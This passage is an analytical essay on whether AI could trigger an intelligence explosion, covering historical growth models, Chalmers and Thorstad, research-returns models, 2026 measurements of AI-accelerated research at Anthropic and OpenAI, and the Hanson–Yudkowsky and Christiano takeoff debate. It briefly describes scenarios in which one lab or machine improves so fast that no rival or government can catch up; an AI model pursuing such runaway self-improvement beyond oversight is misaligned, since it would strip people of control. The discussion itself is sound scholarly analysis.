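Economists have looked for a singularity in estimates of world output, a more definite measure than milestones. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson divided the last two million years into three exponential phases. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, and about every 900 years after they took up farming. Under industry, the doubling time is approaching about six years.

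Each phase was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another phase began with a similar jump in speed, output would double every week or two. Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a phase within the next century.

This evidence is weak because three phases provide only two jumps, which is very little to generalize from. The six-year doubling time also comes from the model, which has industry taking over gradually. World output has never grown that fast for long. At 3% a year, it takes about 23 years to double. The pattern does show that growth has changed speed dramatically before, so a forecast of 3% a year for the next few centuries is also an extrapolation, and from a shorter record.

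Other economists prefer a single accelerating curve. In 1993 Michael Kremer found that larger populations had grown faster for most of the last million years. He explained this much as von Foerster had, by arguing that more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. David Roodman updated this approach in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His model lets growth speed up as the economy gets larger and includes random shocks. When he fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047.

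Roodman read the infinite result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than recent experience suggests, not as a literal forecast. He noted that in a model with limited natural resources, the economy could collapse instead of exploding. Growth in the nineteenth century was also faster than his model predicted from earlier data, and growth in recent decades was slower.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, replied to such work later in 2020 in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that the figures for ancient times are too unreliable to show a steady acceleration. The better data are also consistent with thousands of years of slow growth followed by one large change, the Industrial Revolution. A single change in the growth rate would be very little evidence about whether another is coming.

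TechSpot describes two further difficulties, which also apply to Kremer's results. First, researchers estimate early populations from sparse archaeological evidence and from assumptions about technology and land use. If the estimates assume that better technology supported more people, finding the same link in them is partly circular. Second, adding the United Nations' figures up to 2023 weakens the connection between population size and growth. These figures cover a tiny part of history, but they include the largest populations ever, when hyperbolic growth should be fastest.

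Kremer had some evidence that didn't depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas after the last ice age separated people into groups of very different sizes. By 1500 the largest group, in Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. This supports his causal claim better than a fitted curve does. But there are only a few cases, the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and the evidence from Tasmania is open to dispute.

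### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (circulated in 2015 and published in 2021), William Nordhaus instead began with a cause, worked out how it would affect the economy, and looked for those effects.

He considered cheap computing as the cause. If computers can easily replace workers and other inputs, the economy will devote more and more of its resources to them, its fastest-improving part will come to dominate, and growth will keep accelerating. If they can't, people will spend more and more of their money on whatever computers can't supply, and the slow-improving parts of the economy will hold back the whole. Economists call the ease of such replacement the elasticity of substitution, and the acceleration requires a value above 1.

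An economy approaching a singularity should show signs such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. Nordhaus devised seven tests for such signs and applied them mainly to American data. Five gave evidence against a singularity. The other two, including capital's share of income, showed changes in the direction a singularity would require, but so slow that it would not arrive until about the end of the century or later.

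These are better tests than fitting a curve to history, because they could have revealed an acceleration before it became obvious in total output. But they cover a period in which computers could replace only a limited range of human work. If AI becomes able to do most jobs, computers could become much better substitutes for people within a few years, and earlier data would not reveal this in advance. Nordhaus's results are therefore good evidence that no economic singularity was under way in the 2010s, but weaker evidence about the 2030s.

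### Trends with and without a known cause

Bacteria in a flask of broth may double in number every 20 minutes. Someone who extrapolated from the counts alone could conclude that the descendants of a single bacterium would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. A biologist knows that the bacteria grow by eating sugar, and can calculate roughly when the sugar will run out. The biologist also knows that adding more sugar would restart the growth, which nobody could learn from the growth curve.

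When nobody knows the cause, a long trend still supports a modest forecast. If a quantity has doubled ten times, it is reasonable to expect one more doubling, but much less reasonable to expect ten more. Hyperbolic trends are the least safe to extrapolate because they pack the most growth into the shortest time. Not knowing the cause also limits what sceptics can claim. Every exponential ends, but that is no reason to think a particular one will end soon, as Modis found with the internet.

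When the cause of an acceleration is known, one can ask whether it still operates. Von Foerster and Kremer explained accelerating population growth by saying that more people have more ideas, more ideas produce more food and wealth, and more wealth supports more people. The last step stopped holding in the 1960s, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children instead of more. Nothing in the two thousand years of population data suggested this would happen, but someone who had studied the birth rates of rich families might have suspected it.

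Defenders of the singularity can base their best reply on the same explanation. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that slower population growth cancelled the singularity by breaking the loop, and that AI could bring it back. A richer society no longer produces more people, but it could spend its wealth on computers that do research. More wealth would once again mean more minds and more ideas.

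This version of the argument includes an explanation of why the old trend ended and a proposal for what could restart it, so it doesn't depend on the trend continuing. The historical record matters much less here, since it shows at most that a loop of this kind once sped up growth when humans did the thinking. Whether machines can complete the loop depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. Population figures since the time of Christ can't settle that when new ideas are getting harder to find.

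## Does a machine that designs better machines start an explosion?

Suppose an AI system designs a successor that is 10% better than itself, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the previous one. Each machine designs a better machine, as Good said it would, and the improvements never stop, but their total never exceeds about 21%. If every gain were 10% instead, the fiftieth successor would be 117 times as good as the original. Good's argument therefore needs a further premise about the size of the gains.

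Chalmers stated this premise explicitly in 2010 as the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever a system becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing other intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. A machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer will then be at least 10% better at designing, and its own successor will gain at least another 10%. Chalmers thought the real gains would probably be larger. As evidence, he suggested that Alan Turing's design ability differed only slightly from an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

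In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad finds two faults in this reasoning. First, Turing worked when computing had barely begun and the easiest discoveries were still available. Thorstad accepts that the thesis may have held then, but an explosion requires it to hold through many generations of machines, and one early example can't show that. Second, Chalmers draws a conclusion about the ability to design from a premise about intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still didn't design a computer. There is also no independent reason to think the gap between Turing and an average person was small, and the fact that he designed a computer suggests it was large.

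### What is supposed to increase

"Intelligence" can mean the ability to do well on tests, the ability to design AI systems, or the power to get things done in the world. The evidence that machines are becoming more intelligent usually comes from tests. But the feedback loop depends on the ability to design AI systems, and the conclusion that machines will transform human affairs is about power. A chess program can become far better at chess without becoming better at writing chess programs. An argument commits the fallacy of equivocation if it uses "intelligence" for all three and so treats a rise in one as a rise in the others.

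In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Mike Brock (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody has justified treating intelligence as a quantity. Brock quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and notes that a later search for experts' definitions found about 70. If Brock is right, calling one machine "10% more intelligent" than another may be meaningless.

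The feedback argument can be made without the word "intelligence". Chalmers pointed out that another capacity would do just as well, as long as each step compares the same capacity in the designer and in the machine it designs. An obvious candidate is the amount of AI research a system can do, measured roughly by the number of human researchers needed to match it.

### The condition for an explosion

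A model that economists use to study innovation shows how large the gains have to be. Let A be AI capability and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same computers. The exponent β measures how quickly the problems get harder as AI improves. If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of capability halves the growth rate.

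The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times capability doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. When r is 2, for example, doubling the total research doubles capability twice.

As long as people do the research, R depends on how many of them a company can hire. If AI does all of it, R rises with A. Suppose that it rises in proportion, so that a system twice as capable does twice as much research. Putting A in place of R gives

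growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises with capability, and the curve is a hyperbola. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, AI keeps improving without human help, but at a falling percentage rate.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, this factor is about 0.87 if β is 0.8 and about 1.15 if β is 1.2. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

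| Doubling | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.2 (r = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

If β is 0.8, infinitely many further doublings would fit into the two years after the tenth, whereas if β is 1.2, the eleventh alone would take four years. The two cases are hard to tell apart at the start, because a difference of a few months in one doubling could easily be measurement error. Even in the slower case, capability grows a thousandfold in about twenty years.

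The result depends on research effort rising in proportion to capability, which is a version of Chalmers's thesis. If A is a test score or a number of transistors, this assumption may well be false. Suppose research effort rises only with the square root of A, so a system has to become four times as capable to do twice as much research. Then an explosion requires r to be above 2.

It also depends on computers. Researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas, and the tests use computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to

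labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI supplies more and more labour while computing power stays fixed, λ is only 0.55. The explosive case in the table, with β at 0.8, then has an r of about 0.7, and growth fizzles out. The true r could be higher, because better AI might find ways to run each experiment with less computing power, which would have much the same effect as adding computers.

The model also lets every improvement feed back into research immediately, whereas a new AI system takes time to train. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time between generations rapidly shrinks towards zero. Suppose that each generation takes three months and that successive generations multiply capability by two, four, eight and so on. Capability would then grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity,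 although it would still rise about a thousandfold in the first year.

### A jump in speed

An intelligence explosion, in the sense of ever faster improvement, requires r to be above 1, but progress could be extremely fast for a while even if r is not above 1. Suppose that research effort becomes 100 times larger when AI takes over, because a company can run so many copies. If λ is 1, progress also becomes 100 times faster. With β at 1.2, the growth rate then falls by about 13% with each doubling, so it would take 33 doublings to return to its old level. A more realistic λ of 0.5 would make progress only ten times faster. Physical limits would also probably intervene long before the 33rd doubling, but years of progress could still happen within months.

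*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) relies on a jump of this kind. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The paper estimates that AI systems' research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold and the cost of running a system of given ability falls tenfold. Once machines do as much research as people, total effort would start growing at close to the machines' rate. This assumes that both trends continue past that point, and the growth in computing power depends on investors paying for ever more chips.

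In the online discussion of Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, one defender of the paper stresses the difference between accelerated growth, which has moved to a higher rate, and accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. Thorstad disputes predictions of the second kind. The distinction is correct, but a large enough jump in the growth rate could make human affairs unpredictable even if the rate then stopped rising.

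### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof, arguing that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Some of the claims are certainly extraordinary. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. A critic in the same discussion replies that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most kinds of work and the economy can keep producing more of it, even when ideas get harder to find. That makes the claim less outlandish, but its proponents must then show that both conditions hold. A value of r slightly above or slightly below 1 wouldn't be extraordinary, and nobody should be confident of either without measurements.

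The next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. A machine that took over the research would still face the harder problems that remain.

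Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this decline across many fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort that went into it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry maintained that pace between 1971 and 2014 only by increasing its research effort 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level.

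The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled just over four times. That gives an r of about five, which is above the threshold of one and so supports an intelligence explosion, although many people take the fall in research productivity as evidence against one. Falling productivity shows that β is above zero, but an explosion fails only if β is at least as large as λ. For the American economy as a whole, the figures of Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about a third, which is below the threshold, though ideas got harder to find in both cases.

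Bostrom also got Moore's law wrong, in the opposite direction. According to Harris, he claimed that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, which would mean β was zero and r was infinite. Thorstad is right to correct this, but the correction lowers r to about five, which is still explosive in theory.

The chip industry isn't a working example of such an explosion because transistors don't do research. Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware underneath it, and that objection matters more here. The largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each, exponential growth in computing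 power produced only linear gains in performance.

Linear growth in Elo ratings is less damaging to the case for an explosion than it sounds, at least for the games. Each extra 400 points between two players multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially by another reasonable measure. Neither measure is the true scale of intelligence, and connecting either to research requires a separate argument.

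Thorstad challenged defenders of the singularity hypothesis to produce any plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced one called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, but computing power and spending have too. The trend therefore doesn't show that AI could sustain this growth on its own.

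The fourth difficulty is bottlenecks. AI progress needs algorithms, chips, data and electricity, and if one of them can't improve quickly, it can hold back the rest, much as serial work limits a team of agents. Another critic in the discussion replies that developers can work around a shortage. If they run out of data, for example, they can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. Developers do both, so a single shortage is unlikely to stop progress entirely. But substitutes don't fully make up for a shortage. In Greenblatt's model, doubling labour with the same computers raises the rate of progress by 46%, and even that figure assumes that labour can replace computing power without limit.

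Finally, physical limits mean that growth must eventually end. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, and that a new factory costs billions of dollars. But these limits don't determine how fast AI improves before then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs could still grow about 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other resources. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that today's chips are far from the most efficient way to think.

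Thorstad acknowledges that these objections don't make an explosion impossible. They do show that Chalmers's thesis needs evidence he didn't provide. Finding out whether AI research has an r above 1 requires studying AI research itself, which several groups tried to do in 2026.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 27, 2026), Ramez Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself (r = 1). Naam argued from published data that AI could still automate only short pieces of research, that steady progress required exponentially more money and computing power, and that there was no sign of acceleration. He admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that much better data were necessary.

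METR had better data because Anthropic had invited it to examine its internal records. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR used about 11 weeks of data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimated that on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

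METR and Naam disagree about whether progress has sped up, and METR is probably right. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could think progress had jumped once and then continued at its usual rate. The speed-up is clear only when unreleased models are included, and Naam, like other outsiders, couldn't see those. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. Chan and Huamani add that METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, but does accept access to their models and free use of them.

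On November 20, METR published a separate study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR gave the models tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long skilled people would take to do each one. The models' time horizon, measured in that human working time, was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

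The size of this acceleration depends on which earlier pace is used for comparison. METR's first study, in March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which would make progress nearly twice as fast now. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the earlier pace as four months, which would make progress only about a tenth faster.

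A language model learns to predict text during pretraining, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. On November 22, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which records its models' loss on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR used this record to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have predicted a slowdown.

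Anthropic's capability index, the time horizon and pretraining loss are different scales, so their numbers can differ without contradicting each other, and the differences don't show that OpenAI is accelerating seven times as much as other companies. Progress appears to have sped up on all three scales, but none of them measures research effort, which the growth model requires. Nobody knows how much extra research a model can do when its loss falls by a given amount.

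### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

An acceleration supports the feedback argument only if AI caused it. METR, quoted in Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), guesses that AI caused "a majority (perhaps ≈80%)" of Anthropic's acceleration. METR says it confidently ruled out one rival explanation, faster growth in the computing power Anthropic used for training.

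Tadepalli replied on November 28 that this leaves out the computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong reason to buy them more computers. Counting this growth brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to multiply the effective amount of labour by 3.5 to double the rate of progress with the same computers, but only by 2 if computing power for experiments also doubled.

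The feedback argument shouldn't credit AI with the extra computers, because better software doesn't pay for chips or manufacture them. Giving AI some credit may be fair for other purposes, since Anthropic bought the computers because AI had made them more useful. The world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, and people have to keep investing for that to continue.

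In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra draws a bolder conclusion from METR's findings. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires that progress be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, and adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

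METR's estimate, even if it is exactly right, is not an estimate of r. AI has been taking over a growing share of the work, and that alone would speed up research even if r were well below 1. A company that replaced half of its researchers' work with something almost instant would roughly double its rate of progress, but only once. For the speedup to compound, the faster progress has to produce enough further progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems.

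The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas came closer to estimating it in "Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?", published in mid-November. They compared progress in AI with spending on research and, as Smith recounts, found that progress had accelerated but each unit of it cost more than the last. They also fitted a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

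This is compatible with METR's main result. Progress can speed up while each step becomes more expensive, provided that spending rises fast enough, and the chip industry managed something similar for decades. The two sides disagree about what happens next. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues also think, on preliminary evidence, that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Garicano and Imas have good reason to think an explosion less likely than it would be if ideas stayed equally easy to find. But Moore's law shows that rising costs per step don't rule one out on their own.

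### Is AI research like mathematics?

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded unaided 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that delivers models to users (25%). The rates depend on which tasks staff choose to hand over. As staff learn to trust the agents, staff may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

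These figures measure how much of the work AI can do, whereas METR's assessment of Anthropic measures how fast the results improve. Amdahl's formula roughly connects the two. If agents did 46% of all research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most 1.85 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, although the companies differ and the success rate on short tasks isn't the share of all research that AI can do. At 99%, research would go at most 100 times as fast. Most of the possible speed-up would come from automating the last few tasks, so Naam's observation that in September AI could automate only short pieces of research is weak evidence about what will happen when it can do nearly everything.

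The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon be able to develop better AI. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", also from mid-November, he recalls that models in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research suits models for the same reasons mathematics does: researchers can check the answers, models can practise thousands of times, and many easy discoveries remain for anyone persistent enough to try everything and well read enough to connect distant fields.

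Part of AI research does look like this. Anyone can check whether a new method lowers pretraining loss or makes a program run faster, and the recent fall in loss is what one would expect from Patel's argument. But a proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof with certainty and little compute. To verify an idea about training, a company has to run an experiment, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. A thousand rounds of practice at proving theorems cost far less than a thousand rounds of practice at training frontier models.

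Other parts of the work have no clear answer to check. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The choice of a research direction is similarly hard to check, because it may take months to find out whether it was good, and by then many other things have changed.

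Patel could fairly reply that mathematicians also need taste, and that people once thought it would protect them. A machine that can try thousands of directions also needs less judgment about which to try first. How far that works in AI research depends on how much computing power a wrong guess uses. The most direct test of r would be a company whose agents did almost all of its research while its stock of computers stayed the same. If its models kept improving at an accelerating rate, that would be the evidence the feedback argument lacks. No company has run that experiment, and with so much money going into chips, none is likely to run it soon.

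## Do new technologies arrive in sudden leaps from one place?

Many companies could advance together in an intelligence explosion. But in the more alarming accounts, a single laboratory, or one machine inside it, improves so quickly that within weeks no rival or government can catch up. Critics reply that this repeats the schoolbook story of the lone inventor, and that real inventions come in small steps from many people.

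The alarming scenario combines two claims, that the change is sudden and that it stays in one place. Neither implies the other. Five laboratories could make the same leap in the same month, or one laboratory could pull ahead gradually over years. Evidence that inventors share ideas therefore doesn't show that progress is gradual.

### Inventions made more than once

In 1922 the American social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, and four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. Ogburn thought this happened because an invention becomes likely once its ingredients exist, so once there were boats and steam engines, somebody was going to build a steamboat.

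Some entries on the list are far from simultaneous. The list pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who studied water pressure some 1,800 years later, and Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity with that of three botanists in 1900. A list of duplicates also can't show what share of all inventions are duplicates. But an invention with only one known inventor isn't strong evidence against Ogburn either, since people rarely reinvent what they can already buy or read about.

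*The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011) uses this research to argue that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit within a few months of each other. Lemley thinks this happens partly because rival inventors draw on the same published knowledge. When a component such as a battery suddenly gets cheaper, the same devices also become practical for all of them.

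Lemley traces the aeroplane to many contributors. George Cayley described the basic design, with fixed wings, a body and a tail. Alphonse Pénaud designed a tail that kept a craft stable, Horatio Phillips developed better wing sections, and Otto Lilienthal flew a series of gliders. In 1899 Wilbur and Orville Wright asked the Smithsonian Institution for everything it had on flight, and took advice from the engineer Octave Chanute. They added a method of control in which a single cable twisted the wings and turned the rudder to keep the aircraft stable. Instead of twisting the wings, Glenn Curtiss later used hinged flaps that he had developed with Bell and others.

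Lemley therefore considers the Wrights the inventors of one critical improvement. In IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson reply that this improvement was the ability to fly. They also deny that anyone else was close to flying. The Wrights applied for their patent in March 1903. Curtiss, whom Lemley presents as a competitor, first approached them in May 1906, hoping to sell them engines.

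The disagreement is partly about what counts as the invention. The Wrights inherited most of the aeroplane, as the collective-brain theory would suggest, but they were years ahead of everyone else with the last part. Lemley's history is strong evidence that inventors don't start from nothing, but weaker evidence that an inventor who builds on others' work can't take a long lead. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on how much can happen before the others catch up.

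### Measuring a leap in years

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in 38 trends across about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty, and pursued those that looked likely to contain a jump and had usable data. The sample therefore exaggerates how common jumps are.

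They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years early. They counted a jump of at least 100 years as large, and as robust if, in a researcher's judgment, it clearly broke with an established trend.

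Ten events passed both tests: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a new kind of superconductor. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 32% of the trends contained at least one such jump, and on average these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's progress. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, of which perhaps four would pass AI Impacts' tests. Large leaps happen, but most progress comes without them.

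The transatlantic flight is on the list even though aeroplanes improved gradually. The Wrights' first aircraft flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of a fast liner in 1909. Aeroplanes then got faster every year, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record jumped by about 350 years' worth of progress. AI could produce a similar leap. A system that gets steadily better at each part of a researcher's job may change little until it can do the last part, at which point it can replace the researcher.

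The size of a jump also depends on which trend people expected. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It came around 400 years early against a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships' growth had been closer to hyperbolic, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early on that curve. The hyperbola pointed to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Instead, according to Grace, it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

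### Why nuclear weapons count

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would have the same effect as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, explosives improved from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale, doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, rated about 4,500. That is about 11 more doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace. Using more detailed data, AI Impacts estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress.

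Grace lists several possible explanations. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so nobody could start with a weak bomb and improve it year by year. The United States also spent $23 billion in 2018 prices, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives before.

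The arrival of nuclear weapons looks much less dramatic on a graph of cost, because they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. They also didn't stay in one country for long. The Soviet Union, with help from its spies, tested its own bomb in 1949.

In AI, AI Impacts' investigation found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It covered the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the error rates of image-recognition programs up to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the field's main contest. The finding offers limited reassurance because AI's earlier progress, against which jumps are measured, is fast. METR found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so ten years at that pace would be 33 doublings. If a new model's time horizon were suddenly a thousand times as long as the previous one's, the jump would count as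 three years of progress and be left off the list.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether AI would take off suddenly and in one place. Yudkowsky thought one AI project could go from obscurity to overwhelming power in weeks or even hours. He compared recursive self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists in Chicago built up layer by layer in 1942. Adding layers had little effect until each fission triggered slightly more than one other, and then the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky also expected the gains to stay local, because an AI could keep its discoveries to itself and projects with different designs couldn't easily use them.

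Hanson thought intelligence consists mostly of a huge stock of knowledge and skills rather than a few deep insights about design. No single team can build such a stock faster than the rest of the world combined, and useful parts of it spread because companies sell, copy and steal them. Farming and industry both began in a few places, then spread without any village or factory town taking over the world.

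Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far AI depends on a few insights, and how easily these spread. Language models need an enormous amount of human writing and more computing power than a small team could afford, as Hanson's view would suggest. But models with one fairly simple design learned law, programming and chemistry from that writing, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on general insights better than many specialized programs would have. Hanson has been closer to right about whether AI would come from one place, since several companies in at least two countries now build language models.

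Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, defended a third position in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". He agreed that AI would transform the world very quickly but expected no leap. He argued that because many people want useful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse system before anyone builds one that can transform the world, and the worse system will already be changing a great deal. He also answered the argument from apes and humans. Natural selection was not selecting apes for their ability to invent technology, so a large gain in that ability could appear abruptly as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they are unlikely to overlook such a large and easy gain.

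Christiano called this a "slow takeoff", which has misled many readers. He defined it as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now. The effects of this takeoff also begin earlier than those of Yudkowsky's, because the slightly worse systems come first. Continuous change can be arbitrarily fast. For example, the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population has no jumps.

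Christiano's argument is weakest in assuming that the slightly worse system is useful. An atomic bomb with slightly less than a critical mass hardly explodes. If AI research has a similar threshold, perhaps where machines no longer need people for the last few tasks, progress could speed up abruptly even with many developers competing. AI Impacts reviewed arguments that AGI in particular would arrive by a jump and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so", which seems fair.

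### A few large ideas and many small ones

By one estimate, better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They removed improvements from a small model, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more computing power it needed to do equally well. Most of the improvements had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together had reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

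They then trained models of different sizes and found that the larger the model, the more it mattered to switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, which can process a whole passage at once. They calculated that the effect of a second change also depended on scale. In 2022, developers learned to put less of a computing budget into larger models and more into extra text. The results below extend these findings to the computing budgets of 2023.

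| Source of the gain | Efficiency multiplied by | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Smaller improvements | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

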